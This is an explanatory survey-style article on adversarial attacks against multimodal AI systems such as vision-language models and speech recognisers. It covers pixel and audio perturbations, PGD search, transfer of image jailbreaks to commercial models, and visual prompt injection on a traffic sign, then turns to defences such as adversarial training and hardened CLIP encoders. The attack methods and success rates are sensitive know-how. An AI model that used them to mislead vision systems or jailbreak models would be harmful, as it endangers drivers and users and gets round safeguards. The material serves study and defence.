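# Forms of attack on multimodal AI systems: one modality or several, digital or physical, signal noise or misleading content

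## What a multimodal system takes in, and three ways to sort attacks on it

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of data, or modality, such as photographs and text, speech and video, or the camera images and laser range measurements that a car collects as it drives. The best-studied multimodal systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text or, when they control software or a machine, actions. Anyone who can influence one of the inputs can try to cause a mistake, and researchers call an input designed to do this an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to any input an attacker designed for that purpose, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. This broad definition is useful here because the attacks range from pixel changes that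 no person could notice to a sheet of paper with a sentence on it.

### The path of one input

Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign, and its driving software contains a VLM. The camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Software then prepares the picture for the model. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) lists scaling, central alignment and normalisation as the standard steps. An encoder, the part of the model that handles one modality, turns the prepared picture into vectors. A separate encoder does the same for text, such as the system's standing instructions and a caption from a map service. Fusion combines the two sets of vectors, and a language model uses the result to produce an answer or an action, which in this case should be "stop".

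Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the same path as three equations. For inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in $n$ modalities,

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

where $E_i$ is the encoder for modality $i$, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ is fusion, $g$ is the part that generates the output, and $Y$ is the output. In this scheme $g$ has no access to the picture except through $Z_{\text{joint}}$. If the image encoder produces the vectors of a speed-limit sign, the language model has to reason from a speed-limit sign, and only the other modalities could contradict it.

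A system's builders often use an encoder that someone else trained. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose vectors share an embedding space, so a picture and a fitting caption land close together. VLMs such as LLaVA reuse pretrained encoders of this kind. An attacker can therefore download and study the encoder even when the rest of the system is secret.

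An attacker can alter the sign, the wall behind it or anything else in the camera's view. They can also alter the image file or data stream between the camera and the encoder, or the captions, map entries and retrieved documents that the system takes in as text. Corrupting training data, which creates a fault in the model before it receives any input, is a separate family of attacks. The attacker usually cannot rewrite the encoder, the fusion step or the language model, but a crafted input can exploit a weakness in each. Encoders react strongly to certain tiny changes, fusion can give one modality too much weight, and language models follow instructions without a dependable way to establish who gave them.

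Attacks at these places can be sorted in three ways. The first is by how many modalities the attacker changes. Only the inputs that the attacker alters count, so an altered photograph that makes a VLM write a false sentence is an attack on one modality. If the attacker changes two or more modalities so that the changes support each other, the attack is coordinated.

Attacks can also be sorted by where the change happens. A digital attack changes the file or data stream that the model receives, while a physical attack changes the world in front of the sensor. The physical attacker has less control, because the change must still work after distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera have altered how it looks, and after the image has been scaled and cropped.

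The third way to sort attacks is by whether the change works as signal or as content. A low-level perturbation alters pixel or waveform values to exploit the model's numerical sensitivity, and may mean nothing to a person. A semantic attack uses something the model has learned to interpret, such as a word, a caption or a command.

### Measuring an attack

For low-level perturbations, experimenters need a rule for how much the attacker may change. Write $x$ for the original image as a long list of numbers and $\delta$ for the list of changes, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The usual rule is $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $p$ decides what counts as large:

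$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value. An L2 limit caps the total size of the change. An L0 limit caps how many values change, but not how much each one changes.

L-infinity, L2 and L0 can give very different sizes for the same change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Shifting every value by one gives an L-infinity size of 1, an L2 size of about 388 and an L0 size of 150,528, and nobody would see the difference. Changing a single black pixel to white gives an L-infinity size of 255, the largest possible, an L2 size of about 442 and an L0 size of 3. The two changes are roughly the same size by L2. A sticker on a road sign resembles the white pixel in that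 it exceeds a tight L-infinity limit but can stay within an L0 limit if it is small.

Within the limit, the attacker searches for the most damaging $\delta$. Let $F$ be the whole model and $L$ a loss function, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. An untargeted attack wants any error, and a targeted attack wants a particular one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}})$$

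An attacker who has the model's weights can run this search with gradients.

It is doubtful that such limits describe real attackers well. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but, for most images, a huge change under any of these norms, and that pictures at equal L2 distance from an original can look wildly different. In 2018 they also looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and did not find a convincing one. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter only has to keep the match watchable, and a spammer can build an image from scratch as long as the advertisement gets through. The norms are therefore best taken as a convention that makes experiments comparable and proofs possible. They are of almost no use for describing semantic attacks, since the number of pixels in a word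 does not determine whether a model will act on it.

An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as what they may change. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its weights, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they might have access only to the image encoder. Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, which means building the attack on a substitute model they can inspect and then using it on the real target.

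The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Iablochnikov and Rogachev compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \cdot 100\%$$

and leave out of $N_{\text{total}}$ all pictures that already show the target, since nobody deserves credit for making a model label a cake "cake". Their experiment is a good lesson in how to read such a rate. They optimised a patch of 64 by 64 pixels so that one of CLIP's image encoders would label any photograph "cake". On that encoder it worked for 81% of the pictures. On SigLIP, a related model for which they had not optimised the patch, the figure fell to 21%. They also tried an ordinary sticker of a cake, with no optimisation whatever, and this reached 18% on the first encoder and 15% on SigLIP. Most of what looks like transfer to SigLIP may therefore be the plain effect of cake in the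 picture. With a looser definition of success, "cake" among the five likeliest labels, the optimised patch scored 89% on SigLIP and the ordinary sticker 88%.

Two more measures apply to defences: accuracy on clean inputs and performance against adaptive attacks. Accuracy on clean inputs is how often the system is right when nobody attacks it, and NIST notes that some of the most promising defences lower it. This is a serious drawback in a car. Gilmer and colleagues remark that a sign recogniser that does worse on ordinary stop signs and better on imperceptibly altered ones is not obviously an improvement. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. If a defence hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks, a high score may only mean that it stops the attacks its designers already had. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that if a defence appears to hold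 up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, something is wrong with the evaluation, because the stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one.

### Six attacks on one stop sign

The table below returns to the car at the junction and places six attacks on all three axes.

| What the attacker does | Modalities changed | Digital or physical | Low-level or semantic |
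|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the image file | One (image) | Digital | Low-level |
| Sticks a printed pattern on the sign | One (image) | Physical | Low-level |
| Puts a false word on the sign | One (image) | Physical | Semantic |
| Puts up a written command beside the sign | One (image) | Physical | Semantic |
| Inserts a false caption into the data feed | One (text) | Digital | Semantic |
| Changes camera and laser data together | Two (image and laser range data) | Digital if the attacker edits both streams, physical if an object misleads both sensors | Usually low-level |

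The axes are independent in the sense that an attacker can change an attack on one axis without changing it on the others. If the attacker prints the noise and sticks it on the sign, the attack changes only from digital to physical. If a word then replaces the printed pattern, the attack is still physical and still confined to the image, but it now works through meaning. Combinations missing from the table are easy to construct. For example, a false word on the sign and a map caption that repeats it would be a coordinated semantic attack, half physical and half digital.

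The false word and the written command fall in the same place on all three axes, but they are different attacks. The false word is a typographic attack, which makes the model misjudge what the sign is. The command is a visual prompt injection, where the model may recognise the stop sign correctly but drive on because it follows the instruction on a placard. The command also works only on a system that processes language. A conventional sign recogniser cannot follow a written instruction, because it can only output one of a fixed list of signs.

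Of the six, the printed pattern has the longest record on traffic signs, where an attack's measured success depends heavily on what the experimenter counts. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered harmless signs and logos so that a recogniser classified them as traffic signs. Its success rate, counted as the share of camera frames with the wrong label, was above 95% in one setting. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested printed signs, made with black-box methods, in real driving and consistently fooled a commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured existing attacks on commercial systems at large scale. Some reached 100% success against certain functions of certain systems, but overall the attacks did far worse than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is spatial memorisation, a common design in which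 the system keeps a detected sign and its location in memory. An attack that hides a stop sign in 95 frames out of 100 could still fail if any of the other five is enough for the system to store the sign.

Gilmer and colleagues object to the whole example on the grounds that a vandal can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is strong against attacks that only make a sign disappear, but weaker against the command and the false caption, because removing a sign doesn't let an attacker choose what the car does.

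Some attacks are also hard to place on the axes. For example, some of the attacks that Jain and colleagues review perturb an image or sound so that it corresponds to a malicious prompt. The model answers as if someone had typed the prompt, although a person sees or hears nothing of the kind. Such an attack uses low-level noise to give the model a command. It seems most sensible to classify it by its mechanism, as noise, because a defence that looks for readable text will find none, whereas one that disturbs fine pixel patterns might help.

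Optimisation can also produce meaningful content that nobody intended. Iablochnikov and Rogachev optimised the pixels of their patches, which often ended up showing fragments of the target label. They then tried plain text with no optimisation, and at the largest size it made "cake" the top label for 83% of pictures. The text block and the patch differed in size, so the result does not show which method is more effective, but the encoder evidently gives a lot of weight to written words.

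The line between digital and physical attacks also blurs because many experiments on "stickers", including this one, paste the sticker into the image file. This simulates a physical attack but is strictly a digital one, and it doesn't show whether the same patch would work when printed.

### How surveys sort attacks

Published surveys mostly use other axes. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, because one technique can appear in several modalities and sorting by modality would scatter related work. Integrity attacks make the model's output wrong, safety attacks (jailbreaks) make it produce forbidden content, control attacks make it follow someone else's instructions, and training-time attacks plant a fault for later use. Sorting by goal separates the false word from the command beside the stop sign, a difference the three axes don't capture.

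Of the 65 works in their main table, 20 concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training, with one work counted twice. Images or video appear in 58 and audio in 9. By attacker knowledge, 36 are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 mixed. They take the large share of images as a sign of where researchers have looked, and they seem right not to infer that audio is safer.

The goal-based scheme has no column that separates digital attacks from physical ones, or noise from meaning. One subclass, "discrete triggers", includes optimised patches, symbolic overlays and a 2025 attack designed to work under physical-world constraints. The column for target modalities lists "Image + Text" both for an attack that uses a single doctored image and for one that optimises image and text jointly, so a reader cannot use it to count the coordinated attacks. The column for results mixes success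 rates with drops in accuracy and similarity scores. The survey is meant to cover peer-reviewed work on models with a language model at the core, which excludes detection systems that combine camera and laser data in a car.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on text, audio, images and video in a grid. The columns show which modality the attacker changes, and the rows show which modality the damage appears in. The grid is repeated for four ways of carrying out an attack: optimisation, poisoning of training data, and two kinds of privacy attack meant to reveal what a model's training data contained. The grid is useful because it separates cause from effect. For example, an altered sound that corrupts a transcript and an altered prompt that corrupts a generated picture go in different cells. Empty cells show where the survey found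 no research.

However, each column stands for one modality, so an attack that changes image and text together has no cell of its own. The "optimisation" heading is also very broad. It covers norm-limited noise, rotations, colour changes and patches, including patches that other researchers designed to be printed and used in the street. It also covers a clearly semantic attack, a jailbreak of a voice assistant that wrapped the request in a story about a fictional character. A practitioner who used the grid to choose a defence would find pixel noise and storytelling under the same heading, although a filter that removes pixel noise would not stop an attack that relies on a story.

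## Small optimised changes to an image or a sound

An attacker can shift every value in a picture by less than 2% of its range, which hardly anyone would notice, and reverse a model's answer. A linear model shows how. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The values run from 0 to 1 and the weights average 0.001 in absolute size, so no single value matters much. The attacker may move each value by at most 4/255. They lower the values that have positive weights and raise those that have negative weights, so every change pulls the score down, and together they move it by

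$$150{,}528 \times \frac{4}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a fall from 1.2 to −1.2 cuts the probability of "stop sign" from 77% to 23%.

Random noise of the same size barely moves the score, because about half of the changes push it up and half push it down. If all the weights have the same absolute size, random noise typically moves the score by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than the optimised change does. A model can therefore work on a grainy photograph and still fail on an optimised change that is no larger than the grain. For small enough changes, deep networks behave roughly like linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights.

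### Projected gradient descent

For attackers who have the model's weights, Jain and colleagues name projected gradient descent (PGD) as the typical search method. It repeats a short loop:

1. The attacker fixes an objective, for example a loss that shrinks as the model's answer approaches "speed limit 80".
2. They run the altered picture through the model and compute the gradient, which gives, for every value in the picture, how the loss would respond to a slight increase. Training uses the same computation, but training changes the weights and leaves the picture alone.
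3. They move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. They project the result back into the allowed range. Any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original goes back to the edge of the range.

In symbols, for a targeted attack under an L-infinity limit,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(F(x+\delta_t),\, y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

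where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. An untargeted attack replaces $y_{\text{target}}$ with the true answer and the minus sign with a plus, so that the loss grows. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because an L-infinity limit costs the attacker nothing extra for moving all the values at once, as in the linear example.

Suppose one value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 4 and a step of 1. If the gradient keeps indicating an increase, the value goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104. The next step takes it to 105, and the projection returns it to 104. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step because the other 150,527 values have moved too, so the gradient for this value may change sign and send it back down. With an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks all the changes in proportion until their total size is within the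 limit.

PGD does not necessarily find the most damaging change, so a failed run does not prove that a model is safe. Robust training is a defence that runs PGD while the model is still learning.

### Attacking the encoder or the answer

The attacker of a VLM can aim the loop at two places. They can make the image encoder's vectors resemble those of some other picture, or they can work on the probability of a particular piece of text at the end:

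$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_{\text{target}})\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid x+\delta,\, q\big)$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder, $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and $q$ is the user's question.

An encoder attack needs only the encoder, which is often public. It also doesn't depend much on the user's question, because the language model works from the vectors of the wrong picture in every case. However, the attacker can't choose the wording of the answer. An output attack can aim for an exact sentence, but it needs gradients through the entire model, and a change fitted to one question may fail on another. Both kinds can be targeted or untargeted. An untargeted encoder attack, for example, pushes the vectors away from those of the original picture, and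 the attacker doesn't choose what the model describes instead.

Researchers tried both routes on VLMs early. In 2023 Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, and made it produce both wrong captions and output they had chosen. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) describes that attack as imperceptible white-box PGD. Also in 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues took the encoder route with AttackVLM. They built the noise on public encoders, transferred it to open VLMs such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and found that matching one image to another worked better than matching an image to a text.

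AttackVLM rarely works on more recent commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran it against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with pixel changes limited to 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. It never succeeded with more than 2% of pictures, and loosening the limit didn't help. Open models also differ a lot from one another, so a result for one VLM is a poor guide to the next. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) measured targeted attacks between randomly paired pictures. Success on Granite-Vision rose above 45% at the larger limits, while on Phi-3.5-Vision it stayed around 2% at every limit.

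### The same search on sound

A digital recording is also a list of numbers, each measuring the air pressure at one moment. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second, so ten seconds of speech holds 160,000 values, slightly more than the picture in the linear example. Tiny changes to the samples add up in the same way, and PGD works without modification.

Researchers usually state the size of a change to a recording in decibels relative to the original:

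$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

A change whose peak is 4/255 of the recording's peak has a relative level of about −36 decibels. This is a poor measure of what a listener would notice, because it compares only the loudest moments. A faint hiss can be inaudible under a shouted word but obvious in the pause after it.

The objective is harder to write for speech than for a picture with one label. A speech recogniser has to turn thousands of audio samples into a sentence, and the same sentence can fit the recording with many different timings. The attacker only needs the target transcript, so the loss should reward any timing that produces it. The search can then use whichever timing is easiest to achieve for that recording.

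According to Kapoor and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that an attacker with full access to a speech recogniser could make it transcribe any recording as any chosen phrase. The attack used the loss to find where the waveform could change, then refined the changes step by step. This gave the attacker much more control than making a classifier pick one wrong label from a list. Qin and colleagues then made the changes harder to hear with psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. They placed the changes where the speech would cover them, so the limit on the changes depended on human hearing instead of being the same for every sample. Khare and colleagues developed an attack that works without gradients. They bred successive generations of altered recordings and kept those whose transcripts were furthest from the original or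 closest to a target.

An audio language model feeds the output of an audio encoder into a language model, so it can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. Both attack objectives used on images also apply here. The output attack targets the model's answer, and the noise may have to work with a question that the attacker didn't foresee. The encoder attack tries to make the encoder produce the vectors of another sound. Jain and colleagues point out that reused audio encoders keep their weaknesses, so noise made for ordinary audio classifiers can also fool a larger model.

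An attacker has more targets when sounds, pictures and texts share an embedding space, because noise added to a recording can move its vector next to that of an unrelated picture or sentence. Kapoor and colleagues describe work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that did this with imperceptible changes to sounds and images, causing wrong output in several modalities. A later attack, CrossFire, also aimed at a target in the shared space while keeping the altered input close to the original. Noise can also be used to carry an instruction. The speech-recognition results with the most precise control assume white-box access, and they don't establish whether noise made on one audio language model would work on another.

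### A few pixels, scattered or together

The attacks described so far change every value slightly. An L0 limit instead allows large changes to a few values. This would not work in the linear model, because 16 pixels hold only 48 values, and moving each one across its whole range with weights of 0.001 shifts the score by less than 0.05.

Real encoders are far more sensitive than that. Botocan and colleagues changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or together in a row, column, diagonal or square. They tested four multimodal models that label a picture by finding the best-matching caption, and two conventional image classifiers, using 100 correctly recognised pictures for each. Without gradients, they relied on an evolutionary search that generated changes and kept the best ones based on the model's probabilities, with up to 30,000 queries for a single picture. An operator who watches for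 thousands of nearly identical requests might well notice such an attack.

Against CLIP, 16 scattered pixels produced the attacker's chosen label for 68% of the pictures, and a square of 16 pixels did so for 50%. The square did better against ALIGN, which has a convolutional encoder, and reached 74%. When any wrong label counted as success, the square worked on 99% of ALIGN's pictures, although it covered less than 0.02% of the image. Squares with random colours in random places reached 85% with the same number of attempts, so most of the 99% comes from having 30,000 attempts and the rest from optimisation.

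Botocan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoders process an image. CLIP's encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles, so scattered pixels can disrupt many tiles at once. ALIGN's encoder slides small filters over the image, and a compact square can fill a whole filter. The explanation is plausible for CLIP but less convincing for ALIGN, because scattered pixels were the most effective attack on ResNet-50, a conventional classifier that also uses sliding filters. ALIGN is also the only multimodal model in the experiment with this type of encoder.

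Both conventional classifiers resisted the attacks better than the multimodal models did. The best targeted attack succeeded at most 45% of the time on ResNet-50 and 25% on the other. The researchers suspect that the multimodal models' flexibility makes them more vulnerable, since the conventional classifiers were trained on exactly the labels in the test and the multimodal models were not. The researchers altered each picture after scaling and cropping it. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary photograph would probably do worse, because scaling it down blends neighbouring pixels.

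### The dispute over transfer

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, and few attackers can send 30,000 queries for every picture. The practical danger of noise therefore depends largely on transfer, meaning whether noise optimised on one model also works on another. The published results on transfer look contradictory.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to build a single image that would make a VLM answer harmful requests of all kinds. They used the output objective, summed over many pairs of requests and harmful answers, and worked with more than 40 open VLMs. The optimised image always jailbroke the model they had attacked but had essentially no effect on the others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Attacking eight models at once produced an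 image that worked on all eight and on none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred between VLMs only when the models were near-copies. When two VLMs started from identical weights and one then trained on additional data, an image optimised against one raised the other's share of harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect faded with further training, and an image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three. Images optimised against eight close relatives of the target did transfer strongly, but an outsider will rarely have that many close relatives of a commercial model. The researchers don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

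Niu and colleagues had reported image jailbreaks that did transfer between VLMs, using some of the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scoring explains much of the conflict with their own results. Niu's team counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, so even nonsense would count. They also didn't report success rates for the same models without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave the same VLM one of Niu's published examples without the image, it produced nearly the same harmful text.

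Li and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted a commercial model to describe a picture as if it showed something else, and they used the encoder objective on several public versions of CLIP. Their starting point was that failed attacks tend to spread noise evenly over the picture, without recognisable detail. They therefore cropped the picture at random before each step and matched the crop to the target, so that every region had to carry some of the target's content. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the public encoders and the worst transfer, a sign that the noise had fitted the quirks of those encoders. The success rates on 100 pictures depended heavily on the limit:

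| Limit (out of 255) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

A limit of 16 is high enough that a careful viewer may see the change on a clear sky or a plain wall. The criterion for success is also lenient. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, another model scored the two descriptions for similarity, and any score above 0.3 counted as success. When Li and colleagues required the description to contain every keyword they had assigned to the target, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 95% to 13%. Some attacks still fail the looser criterion, since AttackVLM scored only 2% under it. Models that reason at length before answering were no more resistant. The attack succeeded against OpenAI's o1 94% of the time, perhaps because the reasoning takes place in text, after the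 encoder has already made its error.

The attack still works to some extent against newer models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from two heavily overlapping crops point in almost unrelated directions, because a vision transformer cuts a shifted crop into different tiles. Averaging the gradients of several crops cancels much of this disagreement and keeps what the crops have in common. With this and other changes, the success rate rose from 40% to 61% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on its GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the set-ups are comparable with those of 2025, Claude was then the hardest target but is now easier to attack than OpenAI's models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports success on commercial models, including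 GPT-5.4, but notes that direct transfer is weaker unless the attacker combines several substitute models and varies the input during the search.

The table sets the two main experiments side by side.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get answers to harmful requests | Get a description of a different picture |
| Objective | Probability of the harmful text | Similarity of encoder vectors |
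| Scope | One image for many requests | One altered image for each target picture |
| Freedom to change the image | Each value can take any of 256 levels | At most 4, 8 or 16 out of 255 |
| Success | Answers are more harmful and useful than with an unoptimised image | Similarity of descriptions above 0.3 |
| Targets | Open VLMs | Commercial VLMs |

The results are compatible because they concern different goals. A tight perturbation limit can't explain the failed jailbreaks, since Schaeffer's team had much more freedom to change the image. The team suspects that it may even have had too much freedom, because an image can be changed in so many ways that the search can always find a change that works only on the attacked models.

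Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another explanation. Consider a network that turns an input $x$ into internal vectors $\phi(x)$ and then into a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network computes exactly the same scores, but its internal vectors are a rotated version of the first one's. Any change to $x$ harms both networks equally, since they agree on every input. A change $\delta$ made directly to the internal vectors adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the first network's score and $w \cdot Q\delta$ to the second's, where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation, the harm to the second network is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt them, and its typical size as a share of the original harm is

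$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM much as $\delta$ acts on the internal vectors. In the VLMs they studied, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can use, and no two models had similar vectors after this step. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the converted vectors directly against the language model, the attack did transfer. This tests the theory but is not a practical attack, because an outsider can supply only pixels. Text jailbreaks, which every model takes as ordinary input, transferred between the same VLMs with success rates from 0 to 100%.

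The theory is convincing for jailbreaks but too broad if it covers all image attacks, because Li and colleagues also changed only pixels. Their noise more likely exploits something that all good VLMs have in common. Every VLM that can describe the target picture must respond to its content somehow, so noise that imitates that content can work whatever the internal vectors look like. Jailbreak noise has no such shared content to imitate and must influence a particular language model through a particular projector. Nobody has settled this by testing both goals on the same models with the same limits. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to assume that an attacker without the weights can often make a commercial model misdescribe a picture, while the evidence that noise alone can unlock forbidden answers is much weaker.

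## Defences against small signal changes

The most dependable defence against optimised noise borrows the attacker's own search. In adversarial training, the developer teaches the model to give the right answer for pictures that PGD has altered. Written out, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training pictures $x$ with correct answers $y$. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the most damaging version of each picture that PGD can find. In practice the two alternate. The developer freezes the weights and runs a few PGD steps on a batch of pictures, then updates the weights once on the altered pictures and moves on to the next batch.

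The linear stop-sign model shows why this lowers accuracy. The inner maximum has an exact solution there, in which the worst change lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, or 2.4 at a limit of 4/255. A score of 1.2 stays positive only if the absolute weights add up to less than 76.5, about half their present sum. Halving every weight wouldn't help, since that would halve the score too. Training has to drop the weights on pixels that each carry weak evidence and keep those on pixels that carry strong evidence. The weak evidence was real, so the model does worse on clean pictures without it.

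For a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum loss, so adversarial training gives no proof of robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training also often adds 5 to 10 times more computation.

### Hardening CLIP's image encoder

Since so many VLMs reuse CLIP's image encoder, a developer who hardens this one part can protect all of them. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a method called TeCoA, which retrains the image encoder $E$ and keeps the text encoder fixed. The version that later researchers use trains on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector $t_k$, and the loss is

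$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\, t_k)}}$$

The training loss is small when the altered image is closer to its own class name than to the others. Mao and colleagues reported an average improvement of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The attack used in training was mild, though. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that it used two PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255.

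In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found two faults in TeCoA. It trains the image encoder on one fixed list of class names, so the vectors for pictures of anything else can move away from those of their correct descriptions. It also measures only the angle between vectors, so training can change their lengths. This is harmless when CLIP labels pictures by angle, but a VLM such as LLaVA also uses the lengths, so its language model can receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

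Their own method, FARE, drops the labels and the text encoder and takes the original image encoder $E_0$ as a fixed reference:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| E(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \big\|_2^2$$

The new encoder is trained to give an altered picture the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. Since $\delta = 0$ is among the allowed changes, the loss also keeps the vectors of clean pictures close to their original values. A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into an existing VLM without changing anything else. Training takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

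*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two losses in a method called CARE. The method trains one copy of the encoder on each loss and teaches each copy to match the other's output on clean pictures, which keeps the two copies from diverging. The final encoder uses a running average of both copies' weights. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, in per cent, for the large version of CLIP's encoder after training with a limit of 4/255.

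| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels, so its ImageNet results overstate its performance. The other datasets are a better measure of lost clean accuracy, and on them TeCoA loses 19 points and FARE loses 12. The loss varies by dataset; on one of car models, the original CLIP was right 78% of the time, FARE 64%, CARE 49% and TeCoA 38%. Training FARE with a limit of 2/255 halves its average loss to 6 points, but its accuracy under attack at 4/255 on the 13 datasets then falls to 20.5%. CARE's lead also depends on the size of the encoder. On a smaller version of CLIP, CARE averaged 25.5% under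 attack and TeCoA 25.8%, so CARE's advantage there was in clean accuracy.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the hardened encoders into LLaVA and tried to force it to produce exact sentences, such as a false warning about vaccines. They tested six target texts on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attempt and pixel changes limited to 4/255. Every attempt succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at that limit. The same attack with 500 steps was much less successful and would have made weak models look safe.

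FARE is far more reliable at preventing attackers from controlling a caption's wording than at keeping the caption accurate. Untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any error, still do plenty of damage. On a common measure of agreement with human captions, LLaVA with FARE scored 102.4 on clean pictures and 40.9 under untargeted attack. With the original encoder, it scored 115.5 and 3.1.

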